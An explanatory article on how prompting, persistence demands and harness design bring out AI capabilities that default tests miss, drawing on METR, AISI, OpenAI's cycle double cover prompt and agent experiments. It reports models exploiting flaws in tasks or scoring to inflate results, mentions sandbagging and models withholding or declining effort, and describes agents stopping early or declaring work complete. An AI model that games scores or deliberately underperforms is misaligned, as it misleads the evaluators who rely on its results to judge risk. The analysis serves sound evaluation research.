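# Whether pushing a language model reveals abilities it does not show by default

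## Capability, default performance and the gap between them

A large language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write software or attempt a proof. People who work with these models often report that one does better after a message like "don't give up", "this is solvable" or "I won't accept a partial answer", though none of these contains a hint about how to do the task. The message may keep the model working for longer, change what it treats as possible or what it will claim, or change only how confident the answer sounds. Telling these effects apart requires a clear idea of what a model's score measures.

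Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers measure the length and price of a model's work in tokens. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In post-training, a later stage, developers turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, uses tools and declines some requests. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, controls what it can still see of its earlier work and ends the run.

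### Capability as a best score

Cognitive scientists, following Noam Chomsky, have long distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the way that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test of whether she understands that other people hold false beliefs simply because the wording of the question confused her. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to models, whose results can shift with the format of a prompt or a limit on output length.

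*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. Roughly, a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. The paper's example is translating single French words into English. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations.

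On that definition a model either possesses a capability or lacks it, whereas test scores come in degrees and depend on how much work the tester pays for. So it helps to write the conditions in. Let E be a set of elicitation methods, that is, ways of trying to bring out a model's best. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a typical list in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, a program that makes the model revise its work in rounds, several copies of the model criticising each other. Let B be the budget, the tokens, time or attempts that the tester allows. And let S(e, B) be the average score that the model gets on a fixed set of tasks under method e and budget B. Then the model's capability relative to E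 and B is

C(E, B) = the maximum of S(e, B) over all methods e in E.

Nobody computes this maximum. Testers try only a few of the methods in E, so the best score they report is at or below C(E, B). Raising the budget cannot lower C, as long as E includes methods that leave the extra budget unused. A measured "ceiling" is therefore a lower bound, and a better prompt or a larger budget may raise it. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI describes capability as a curve over the amount of computation an agent may use. One of its cyber tests was a simulated attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could do it.

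A model's score is a lower bound on its ability only if the score is not inflated. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR had estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours, but its reviewers then found that some of the successes exploited flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Luck can also inflate a score. If a tester tries fifty prompts on the same questions and reports the best result, that result is partly due to chance, so careful testers choose the method on one set of tasks and score it on another.

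### The elicitation gap

Default performance is the score a model gets with an ordinary prompt, ordinary settings and no insistence: S(e0, B0). Elicited performance is the score the same model gets after someone has tried to bring out its best, by a stated method and at a stated cost: S(e1, B1). The elicitation gap is the difference,

gap = S(e1, B1) − S(e0, B0),

with the same tasks and the same weights on both sides. If developers retrain the model in between, the difference may show a new ability and no longer just the display of an old one.

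The formula gives the size of the gap but not its cause. Suppose a model solves 40 problems out of 100 with a plain prompt and 10,000 tokens per problem, and 60 with the words "do not give up" and 50,000 tokens. The added words or the extra tokens may account for the whole 20-point gap, or the words may have helped only because the model had more tokens to use. Distinguishing between these explanations requires further runs that change one thing at a time. The size of the gap also depends on what counts as the default, since a poorly written default prompt makes the gap larger. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, concludes more generally that a capability claim without its elicitation method is only a claim about a testing configuration.

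### Four things that hold a score down

METR (2024) published guidelines for evaluators that sort failures by whether more elicitation would fix them. METR calls a failure "spurious" if a small amount of training, a better harness or a bug fix would remove it across nearly all tasks, and "real" if it has no obvious fix. It described these recommendations as informed guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment. Its examples cover four different reasons why a model may score below its capability.

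The simplest reason for the gap is that the model stops early. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests agents on writing mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Some agents reported a problem unsolved after using only a small fraction of their budget, so the researchers added a rule that rejected such early reports and made the agent continue. With the rule, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with 201 verified proofs. It would have had 184 if its runs had ended when it first gave up. But of the 88 problems on which the rule forced it to continue, 71 stayed unsolved. Agents can also stop early on longer projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents working on research questions each used less than half of its budget for model use, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer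 had rejected its paper.

A model may also believe that the task is impossible, in the sense that its text or reasoning treats the task as undoable and its actions follow. METR describes a model that expects tasks to fall within some range of difficulty and so concludes, when one seems too hard, that the instructions contain a mistake or that a file is missing. This conclusion is sometimes correct, and METR lists missing resources and ambiguous instructions among the bugs that evaluators should look for in their own tasks. Distrusting hard tasks will cause a model to miss some solutions, but a model that never does so will keep working on broken tasks or fake a result.

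A model may also deny or withhold an ability. It may write that as a language model it cannot use the internet, even though the harness offers it a browser. It may refuse on ethical grounds, or do part of the work and suggest that the user finish the rest. It may deliberately underperform on a test, which is known as sandbagging.

Finally, the harness may handicap the model. METR's simplest example is agent code that accidentally cuts off part of the task instructions before they reach the model. Rewording the remaining instructions cannot restore the missing part.

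These causes overlap, since a model that believes a task is impossible has an obvious reason to stop early. They matter because pressure could plausibly change when a model stops, what it believes and what it denies, but can do very little when the harness is at fault. It should do equally little for a real failure, where the model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept however often someone sends it back. More persistence is also not always an improvement. METR counts giving up on a particular approach too easily as a "tradeoff", a flaw that is easy to correct on any one task but may have no correction that works on every task. Its list of tradeoffs also includes pursuing unpromising strategies for too long.

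### Pressure and help

Pressure is text that adds insistence, stakes or demands without adding information about how to solve the task. "Try harder" is pressure, while "Your second lemma is wrong" is help because it locates an error that the model had failed to find. If the next proof is correct, whoever found the error deserves part of the credit. When a message contains some of the solution, the new score no longer measures the model alone. Greenblatt and colleagues drew the same distinction between the translator and the dictionary.

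Real messages can push a model and also give it information, most commonly through their timing. If a user replies "not good enough" only when he has spotted a mistake, the reply contains nothing about the task, but the model can infer from receiving it that the answer is wrong. The rule in *AutoformBench* avoids this problem because it responds to the agent's own report of failure, so the agent learns nothing new from the timing.

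A feasibility cue, a statement that the task is solvable or that a high score is within reach, is also a borderline case, because it gives the model information about whether the task can be done, but not how. This is usually harmless for a programming task, but when the model must either prove or refute a conjecture, "a proof exists" gives away half the answer. Many prompts that pass for encouragement also combine pressure with other kinds of help. For example, "don't give up, you have 50,000 tokens left, check each step" contains pressure, a fact about the budget and advice on method. If a prompt like this improves performance, the improvement is not evidence that the pressure helped.

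### A large gap without any pressure

In July 2026 OpenAI published an unusually clear example of a gap between capability and default performance that had nothing to do with insistent prompting. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player must work out by playing, without instructions. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with a human baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on it, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics.

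OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gap in scores to what the official harness let the model remember. GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before each move. The harness discarded that reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each turn from only a record of past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. OpenAI reran the games with two settings that it already uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from one action to the next, and the other, compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning.

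On the benchmark's public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, compared with an estimated 48% for the average human tester. That is an elicitation gap of 25 points with the same weights and tasks, and neither setting added any encouragement. Extra computation does not explain the gap, because the model wrote about one sixth as many output tokens in the higher-scoring setting. OpenAI's article also gives a score of 7.8%, but on a different set of tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts that score next to the 38.3%, which makes the gain look nearly fivefold, although it is just under threefold on the same tasks.

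OpenAI had an interest in the result because it was testing its own model, but ARC Prize later found the same pattern with a newer model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model's best score on the non-public tasks was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves reasoning and uses compaction. The size of the gap depended on the starting score, which varied with reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model deliberates. Changing the harness raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort, from 62.7% to 98.6%, and by 80 points at low effort, from 17.5% to 98.0%. The second harness also cost less at every effort level.

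Whether such settings are fair depends on which methods belong in E. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI's results by saying that general-purpose settings open to all users are acceptable, but a harness built for the benchmark, or one that contains knowledge of its format, is not. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, because comparing models under one plain interface and measuring the best a model can do are different tests.

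### Why the gap matters for judgements of risk

Governments and developers use test scores to decide whether a model is safe to release. To rule out that a model can help with a cyberattack, for example, they need an upper bound on what it will do for any user. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields such a bound. Testing alone gives only a lower bound, so evaluators have to argue for the upper bound. In the essay's example, 100 full-time contractors try to misuse a model. If they fail, and if they are more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they stand in for, the terrorists would probably fail too.

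METR's guidelines give practical reasons to expect that outsiders will find abilities a tester missed. Thieves who steal a model's weights can retrain it. A widely used model has many users, who each try different things. A developer might even have adjusted a model to fail the specific tasks in a test while leaving most of the ability intact. In a companion report, METR (2024) suggested adding a safety margin to measured scores to account for abilities that later elicitation might unlock. The margin would have to be large, given research cited by AISI in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. In AISI's own cyber tests, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the leading models complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14.

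*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It warns that evaluators may underestimate abilities which a model "possesses but does not display under default settings", and that elicitation may overfit and so misstate what the model can do.

Pressure is by far the easiest method in E to use. Building a better harness takes engineers, and retraining takes access to the weights, but anyone can type "keep going". If such a prompt brings out an ability, every user already has access to it, and an evaluator who tests only with a neutral prompt will understate what the public can do with the model on the day of its release.

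## Prompts that told models not to give up

On 10 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem about networks. OpenAI also published the prompt, which told the model to persist. The prompt is more than a page long, and much of it is about how to organise the search and check the result. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (2026) therefore oversimplifies when it says "all it took" was telling the model not to give up.

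### The conjecture and its proof

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines between them, called edges. A cycle is a loop that doesn't repeat a vertex, and a cycle double cover is a list of cycles that uses every edge exactly twice. For example, the edges around each face of a cube form a cycle, and these six cycles are a double cover because each edge borders two faces. A bridge is an edge whose removal cuts part of the graph off from the rest. No cycle can include a bridge, because there is no other way back. The conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has a cycle double cover.

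Most press reports called the conjecture 50 years old. Zhang (2026), in *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, cites a 1987 letter from the graph theorist Bill Tutte as evidence that it is at least 80 years old. Mathematicians had proved the conjecture for several special classes of graph but never in general.

The argument in OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* takes about two pages. It is enough to consider graphs with exactly three edges at each vertex. Two mathematicians showed in the 1970s that one can label every edge of a bridgeless graph with a non-zero string of three bits, so that the labels at each vertex add up to zero (adding bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0). The proof replaces each label with a pair of strings, chosen so that each string appears either twice or not at all around any vertex. The edges that carry any given string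 therefore form separate cycles. Since every edge carries two strings, these cycles cover every edge twice.

Such pairs are easy to find around a single vertex. If the labels are x, y and z = x + y, then {t, t + x}, {t + x, t + z} and {t, t + z} work for any string t. But the choices of t at the two ends of each edge must give the same pair, which amounts to a system of linear equations. If the system had no solution, some of the equations would add up to 0 = 1. The proof rules this out with a parity argument. Each edge that contributes to the sum counts twice, once at each end, so the total is always zero.

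The mathematician Carmesin, in *The cycle double cover theorem*, states that the proof is correct and lists several independent versions in Lean, a proof-checking language. Krystal Guo formalised the core argument, and Carmesin and two colleagues produced another version, as did OpenAI. Geelen (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*, and Oum (2026), in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI*, have rewritten the proof for human readers. Stronger versions of the problem remain open. Oum notes that this proof sorts the cycles into at most eight groups, and that mathematicians suspect five would be enough.

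### What the prompt contained

The passages in OpenAI's *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"* do several different jobs:

| Passage | Content | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Task statement | Definitions and the exact theorem to prove | Specification |
| Assumption | A complete affirmative proof exists | Feasibility cue |
| Standard of success | Partial results, special cases and reductions to other unproved conjectures do not count | Specification and pressure |
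| Agents | Up to 64 at once, with no fixed division of labour | Computation |
| Search heuristics | Start with diverse approaches, hide the current favourite from most agents, drop stalled routes | Method |
| Adversarial checking | Some agents attack every candidate proof, using a list of likely errors | Method, with some subject knowledge |
| Rules for stopping | No partial results or accounts of the difficulty; at least eight hours before giving up | Pressure and a demand about the budget |
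| Limits on search and answers | No web search for a solution or for the problem's status; no answering that the problem is open | Pressure and a limit on information |

The pressure mostly consists of ruling out ways to stop. A model asked to settle a famous open problem can accurately reply that the problem is open and summarise what people have tried, without attempting to solve it. OpenAI's prompt forbids this reply in instructions that contain no mathematics. The instructions also forbid more sophisticated versions of the reply, such as reducing the problem to another hard problem, giving a "best effort" summary or explaining why the question is difficult.

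The instruction to assume that a proof exists serves the same purpose. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* (2026), the assumption cuts off the model's "most likely honest answer". Agents that take the conjecture to be true also need not spend time looking for a counterexample. No proof was public at the time, so OpenAI was betting that the conjecture was true. If it had been false, 64 agents would have been looking for a proof that did not exist. Famous conjectures can be false, and OpenAI had earlier settled another one, the unit distance problem, with a counterexample.

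The heuristics and the checking instructions describe how to work. A root agent is told to direct the others, group them by the mathematical idea they are using, and redirect some when too many converge on one. The instructions also include a warning against a common research mistake, reducing a conjecture to a neat lemma that turns out to be just as hard to prove. The root agent should mark such a route as blocked until someone proposes a new mechanism. A human research group could use most of this advice on any problem.

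Some parts of the prompt come closer to helping with the proof. The prompt lists about ten kinds of approach, including algebraic viewpoints and "flow formulations". The successful proof combines linear algebra with a flow, the technical name for the zero-sum labelling. This is only a slight hint, since any graph theorist would have listed both. The prompt also lists more specific likely errors, such as closed walks that repeat an edge and so are not cycles, and reductions that accidentally create a bridge. Checking for such errors helps to explain how the model could return a correct proof rather than merely a confident one, although the checkers were agents of the same system, not an independent verifier.

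The prompt also gives contradictory instructions about failure. One heuristic allows the root agent to report the strongest result it has rigorously proved and the exact remaining gap. A later passage forbids returning with any partial result or missing lemma. A model that found no proof would have had to break one of these instructions, and if it followed the later one, it could not stop honestly.

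The instruction to spend "at least 8 hours" on the problem has attracted the most attention, but OpenAI reports that the run took just under an hour. Nobody seems to have checked that figure independently. The model either disregarded the minimum or treated a finished proof as an exception to it. The 64 agents may have worked more than eight hours in total, but the prompt contains nothing about counting time that way. The instruction may still have made the model less likely to stop after ten minutes.

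Running 64 agents for an hour also takes far more computation than an ordinary chat. A reader on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, estimated that at the normal speeds of an earlier model, the agents would write between 9 and 16 million tokens, at a cost of several hundred dollars. This is a rough guess that depends on the assumed speed and price.

### Models that decline because people have failed

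Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that most of the prompt is "scaffolding aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort". "Scaffolding" could include the agents and the heuristics as well as the insistence on not giving up, so the prompt may raise the model's effort partly by organising it. Sutherland did not single out the encouragement as the cause of the success. The magazine went further, calling the eight-hour instruction perhaps the most important part.

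The magazine adds that the prompt fits the experience of many mathematicians, who say that models try to avoid looking for a new proof by pointing to humans' failed attempts. The article gives no names or numbers, so it shows that the complaint is familiar but not how often the behaviour occurs.

Programmers describe the same thing. On Hacker News, the commenter mNovak remarked on how much of a prompt for OpenAI's newest model amounted to telling it to actually solve the problem. Another reader replied that models had refused even to attempt P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether every problem whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. He said he had to "battle" to get some promising suggestions out of them. Refusing may have been reasonable in that case, because an hour's work on P versus NP will almost certainly fail.

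Other readers offered explanations. One suggested that models misjudge hard problems and abandon promising approaches too soon because their training text contains a long record of human failure. If so, telling a model to ignore a problem's reputation could help without teaching it anything. Another reader thought that much of OpenAI's prompt would be bad advice for most tasks, because a broad search with no deadline gives poor results for a long time, while a narrower one usually finds something decent quickly. A model that stops early on open problems may therefore be misapplying a habit that serves most users well. Both explanations are guesses, and both could be true.

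Sutherland argues that once a problem has a reputation for being hard, experts and students may spend less time on it, so the reputation sustains itself. He expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

### Milder prompts

Three months earlier, a much shorter prompt had led to another success. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left many conjectures, which a public website now collects. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave number 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro without knowing the problem's history. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* (2026), he was trying Erdős problems on an idle Monday to see what the model would produce.

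The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Each set has a score, the sum of 1/(a log a) over its members a. Erdős conjectured that the score can exceed 1 by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as the smallest permitted member grows. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had proved a related Erdős conjecture in his doctoral thesis, had tried to prove this one but got stuck.

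A reader copied Price's prompt into pr337h4m's Hacker News thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. The prompt tells the model not to search the internet and presents the problem as a test of how well it can write "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs". It asks for a full proof or disproof and ends with a reminder that the argument may need creative elements. The model worked for 80 minutes and 17 seconds.

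Price's prompt applied less pressure than OpenAI's. It set no minimum time, did not forbid the model to give up, and did not claim that the conjecture was true, although calling the task a test suggests that an answer exists. One reader suspected that the ban on searching may have mattered because it kept the model from reading that the problem was open. Another wondered whether the request for novelty had helped. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, whereas the model used a formula well known in related areas that nobody had thought to apply. A request for novelty would plausibly encourage that, but Price submitted only one version of the prompt, so his result does not show whether the model would have used the formula without the request.

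Lichtman called the model's raw proof "quite poor" and said an expert had to sift through it to work out what it meant. He and Tao then wrote a shorter version. The central idea came from the model, but without those experts Price would have had only a solution that looked right to him.

Repeatedly asking for improvements is a different technique, and programmers have used it for longer. In January 2025 the data scientist Max Woolf asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a small Python program, then replied to each version only with a request for better code. After four such requests the program ran roughly 100 times faster than the original. Unlike the mathematicians, Woolf had a baseline, because he could time the first version. But he had originally asked for a working program, not a fast one. His later requests implied that working code was not enough, and each round also gave the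 model more tokens and an existing program to improve. When Woolf used a longer prompt that asked for optimised code from the outset, the first version was already dozens of times faster than his original baseline, so he could have achieved much of the gain by stating the goal clearly the first time.

### The case for taking these reports seriously

The best argument for the practitioners is that the models solved a kind of problem where persistence may help. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, described the cycle double cover proof as short and elementary, and thought that someone could have found it in the 1980s. According to The Decoder, he traced its main ideas to at least a 1983 paper, which OpenAI's write-up does not cite. He guesses that the decisive step was a small and slightly counterintuitive change to the natural labelling. In his view, a human would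 try the natural version, see it fail and conclude that the problem was as hard as everyone said, while the AI "does not get discouraged and keeps trying small variations".

Tao's account of the Erdős problem is similar. He said the people who looked at it "made a slight wrong turn at move one", and he also mentioned a mental block. In both cases the tools already existed, and experts had either stopped looking or looked in the wrong direction. If models learn the experts' pessimism along with their mathematics, they may know enough to solve such problems and still decline to try. Text that blocks the pessimistic answer would then reveal an ability the model already has, as people who use these prompts claim.

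The results are also more than a change of tone, since Lean has checked the cycle double cover proof, and pressure that only made the model sound more confident could not have produced it. OpenAI's staff, who know the model better than anyone and had every reason to get the best out of it, also chose to include these instructions. Their choice is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding a sentence to a prompt takes almost no effort, so they had little reason to test whether each one worked.

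Bloom's explanation is also not clear evidence that the insistent parts of the prompt helped. If success depended on trying small variations on an idea that had just failed, that persistence might have come from the model's ordinary reasoning or from having 64 agents. The instruction to mark stalled routes as blocked might have discouraged such retries. A record of the run could show whether agents had started to give up and then continued because of the prompt, but OpenAI released the prompt and the finished proof without the model's full working.

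### No plain run, and few published failures

These mathematical reports give an elicited result but no default result to compare it with. OpenAI has not published a run in which the same model, with the same agents, received only the statement of the conjecture. Such a run might have failed. The new model might also have found the proof with any sensible prompt, or it might have needed the 64 agents but not the instruction not to give up. The published result is consistent with all of these possibilities. *AutoformBench*, by contrast, recorded what each agent had achieved when it first tried to stop.

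Price's older model solved an open problem without a prompt that insisted on a minimum effort, which suggests that such insistence is not always necessary. The comparison is loose because the problems differ and his prompt was not entirely plain.

People reran Price's problem, but not in a way that isolates the effect of the wording. In pr337h4m's thread, one reader reported that GPT-5.5 Pro returned a proof after 17 minutes, and another got an answer in 20 minutes but said he could not tell whether it was right. A third used the same prompt with a Pro model and got an immediate answer with no visible reasoning. Someone on the free plan got "no where close" with it. Nobody in these exchanges reported checking the new proofs or trying the problem without Price's framing. At most, the reruns hint that the choice of model and its reasoning time matter a great deal, since the same prompt failed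 on the free plan.

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of either problem with a plain prompt. Without that comparison, the usual inference that the model succeeded because someone told it not to give up rests only on the fact that it succeeded after being told.

Selective reporting makes it even harder to infer that insistent prompts helped. Tao has warned that negative results with AI rarely get published while positive ones go viral, and Bloom noted that companies are attacking many open problems at once and "only reporting the successes, of course". If a company tries 100 open problems with a 1% chance of solving each, it has a 63% chance of at least one success to announce. If every attempt used an insistent prompt, the announced success will have used one too, even if the insistence did nothing.

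The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026) describes a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven track AI attempts at Erdős problems, including failed ones. Only 1–2% of attempts succeeded, mostly on the easier problems. That figure dates from early 2026, before the models that solved the two problems above, so current rates may well be higher. Still, looking only at published successes would have been very misleading at the time. An overall success rate doesn't show whether insistent prompts work better than plain ones, though. Testing that would require recording the wording of each attempt and comparing attempts on the same problems with the same model.

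The same kind of selection can happen within a single problem. Neither OpenAI's prompt document nor its proof says how many earlier runs or versions of the prompt there were. Several readers in mNovak's thread suspected that the very specific warnings were responses to previous failures, and one asked whether OpenAI had released anything about those failures. If OpenAI revised the prompt after each failed attempt at this conjecture, some of the published version's success may be due to luck or to what OpenAI learned from those attempts.

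OpenAI was more open about an earlier project. In February 2026 it tried all ten problems of First Proof, a set of research-level questions that mathematicians posed from their own fields. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) includes all ten attempts. The company believed at least five were probably correct, and it withdrew its initial claim to have solved another after outside experts examined the proof. It also disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked fruitful, and had picked the best of several attempts for some problems. The model was still in training and solved more problems as it improved. Readers can see the failures as well as the successes, but they cannot attribute the successes to prompting, because the weights changed between attempts and some of the messages guided the model as well as telling it to try again.

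Testers could still try a plain prompt on the cycle double cover conjecture while OpenAI keeps the original model available. They would have to block web access, because the proof is now public, and avoid newer models that may have learned it in training. They would also need to run each prompt several times. OpenAI has not revealed how often its own prompt fails, so a single failure with the plain prompt would be weak evidence that the wording mattered.

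## Early stopping and beliefs about whether a task can be done

OpenAI published a successful run with an insistent prompt but no plain run for comparison. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports runs with and without pushing, using seven agents on the same research problems. Without pushing, the session ended when the agent stopped. With pushing, the harness sent the agent back to work until it had an acceptable proof or had used up three hours. Agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models mostly stopped within minutes when they weren't pushed, and they solved more problems when they were.

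### Forty recently solved problems

The main test uses 40 mathematical questions that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. AI systems supplied the key mathematics for 27 of the solutions and people for the other 13. The 40 come from a larger set that includes both conjectures described above, the cycle double cover conjecture and Erdős problem 1196. The test's runs cannot replace the missing plain runs, though, because the models are different and the task is to write a proof in Lean.

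Each agent received a formal statement of the problem, a workspace where it could compile and test its own Lean files, and a prompt that stated the time limit. Yao and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if two independent Lean checkers accepted the proof. A confident explanation or a correct guess on a yes-or-no question did not count. Each agent had one attempt at each problem in each of three conditions. Closed-book agents could not look anything up. Frozen-retrieval agents could search several archives, but only for material that was public before 6 January 2026, when none of the solutions had appeared. Live-web agents could find the solutions online.

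Even a closed-book agent's training data may contain a solution. Yao and colleagues therefore give a second, contamination-free count for each model. It excludes problems that the same developer's models had helped to solve, and problems whose solution appeared before the model's training data ended. This leaves 30 problems for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but only 15 for the two OpenAI models.

Continuation means sending an agent back to work in the same session after it has stopped. Here the message that reopened the session included the remaining time, the status of the agent's submission and some concrete work to try with its tools. Because the message contained more than pressure to continue, the experiment does not show what that pressure would have done by itself.

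### What continuation changed

In the closed-book results below, the plain runs are before each arrow and the runs with continuation are after it. The times also cover ten problems that are still open.

| Agent | Median minutes worked | Solved, out of 40 | Solved, contamination-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 → 5.1 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 3, out of 30 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 3.1 → 180.0 | 2 → 7 | 2 → 4, out of 15 |
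| GPT-6-luna | 1.7 → 180.0 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 2, out of 15 |
| Kimi-K3 | 30.3 → 179.2 | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3, out of 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | 90.0 → 180.0 | 2 → 0 | 2 → 0, out of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.2 → 179.2 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 1, out of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 180.1 → 180.0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0, out of 19 |

Across all three conditions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two GPT models stopped after a median of 0.3 to 4.1 minutes, out of the 180 available. They had often barely tried. GPT-6-luna left no Lean proof file in any of its 50 plain closed-book runs, and Claude left a file in only three of its runs. Continuation raised the number of runs with a file to 36 for GPT-6-luna and 33 for Claude, but most of the files did not contain a valid proof.

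The agents that had stopped earliest gained the most. Together, Claude and the GPT models went from 2 solutions to 13. The other four agents, which use open-weight models, went from 7 to 6. Qwen3.8-27B had reached the time limit in 46 of its 50 plain runs, so continuation could add almost nothing. Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are better evidence that time alone is not enough. Continuation stretched their typical run from about half an hour or less to almost three hours, but they gained only one solution between them.

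GLM-5.3 went from two solutions to none, which could not have happened if continuation had only extended the plain runs. The two rules must have applied to separate attempts, so chance contributes to every difference in the table. The frozen-retrieval runs serve as a rough repeat because the archives held none of the solutions. In those runs, Claude rose from 1 to 3 and GPT-6.1-sol from 2 to 5, but GPT-6-luna stayed at 0 and GLM-5.3 at 2. These results support the gains of the two stronger agents and cast doubt on the smaller changes, though counts this low need a significance test before anyone relies on them.

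The solutions were also concentrated on a few problems. Without the live web, the agents produced 53 solutions in total under both rules to only eight different problems, and 44 of those solutions were to three problems that people had solved with short constructions. Contamination may also explain part of the gain. GPT-6.1-sol solved three problems outside its contamination-free set, and did so only under continuation, so the extra hours may have helped it reconstruct arguments from its training data.

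Continuation had its largest effect on the live web. Claude went from 6 solutions to 24, GPT-6.1-sol from 15 to 27 and GPT-6-luna from 4 to 16. In 167 of the 181 live-web successes the agent had fetched a published solution, so these figures are weak evidence of mathematical ability. They are still the clearest evidence that stopping early was a mistake, because a search could find the answer and Claude typically gave up after 0.4 minutes.

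Continuation did not always get an agent to work. The harness ended a run as "stalled" if the agent used no tools in 20 consecutive replies, or in 30 out of 40. The agents did not know about this rule. Claude stalled in 41 of its 50 closed-book runs, repeating that it could make no progress. GPT-6.1-sol kept working, but it ran out of time in 40 of its 50 closed-book runs, a total of 120 hours without an acceptable proof.

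Yao and colleagues conclude that models have some ability to solve open problems, but that it takes "appropriate prompting and harness design" to bring it out. Their runs support the claim about harness design. They did not compare different wordings of the prompt, so the claim about prompting rests on other evidence.

### How much of a budget an agent uses, and how well

In June 2026 Fulcrum Research, a group that studies AI agents, published an experiment that varied both the wording and the harness. It separates two quantities that a final score combines: propensity, which is how much of its budget an agent uses before it stops, and efficiency, which is how much its score improves per unit spent. An agent can do badly because it stops while its score is still rising, or because its score barely rises as it spends more. Telling the agent to continue should help in the first case, but not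 obviously in the second.

*Inverse Rubric Optimization* describes the kind of task Fulcrum used, in which an agent has to discover the preferences of a hidden judge, a second model with a secret scoring guide. In this experiment the agent wrote a prompt, a smaller model wrote poems from it, and the judge scored the poems. Each score used one "label" from a fixed budget. The agent could study the scores, revise its prompt and try again. Its final prompt then received a score on fresh samples, so the result did not depend on the agent's own opinion of its success. Claude Opus 4.6 served as both agent and judge in most runs. Fulcrum used five different judges and ran the experiment several times with each.

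By default, the agents used more labels when given a larger budget, but the share they used shrank as the budget grew. They left much of the largest budget, 10,000 labels, unused. The best combination of prompt and harness roughly doubled the final score at every budget size.

### Telling an agent that a high score is possible

One of Fulcrum's prompts was a feasibility cue. It told the agent that the judge's preferences could be learned from the feedback and that some prompt would score around 9 on the judge's scale, so a score of about 4 was far from the best. With a budget of 1,000 labels, adding only this passage raised GPT-5.5's final score from 0.133 to 0.412 on Fulcrum's normalised scale. The cue also helped Claude Opus 4.6, but by less.

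In Fulcrum's measurements, Opus 4.6 did not use more labels when its prompt combined the cue with general advice on how to experiment. With 10,000 labels available, it stopped after slightly fewer than before, but wrote about 1.3 times as many tokens and scored higher. These results do not support the explanation that a hopeful agent carries on for longer, at least as measured by labels. The prompt raised the agent's efficiency per label, apparently in part because the agent thought more about each result.

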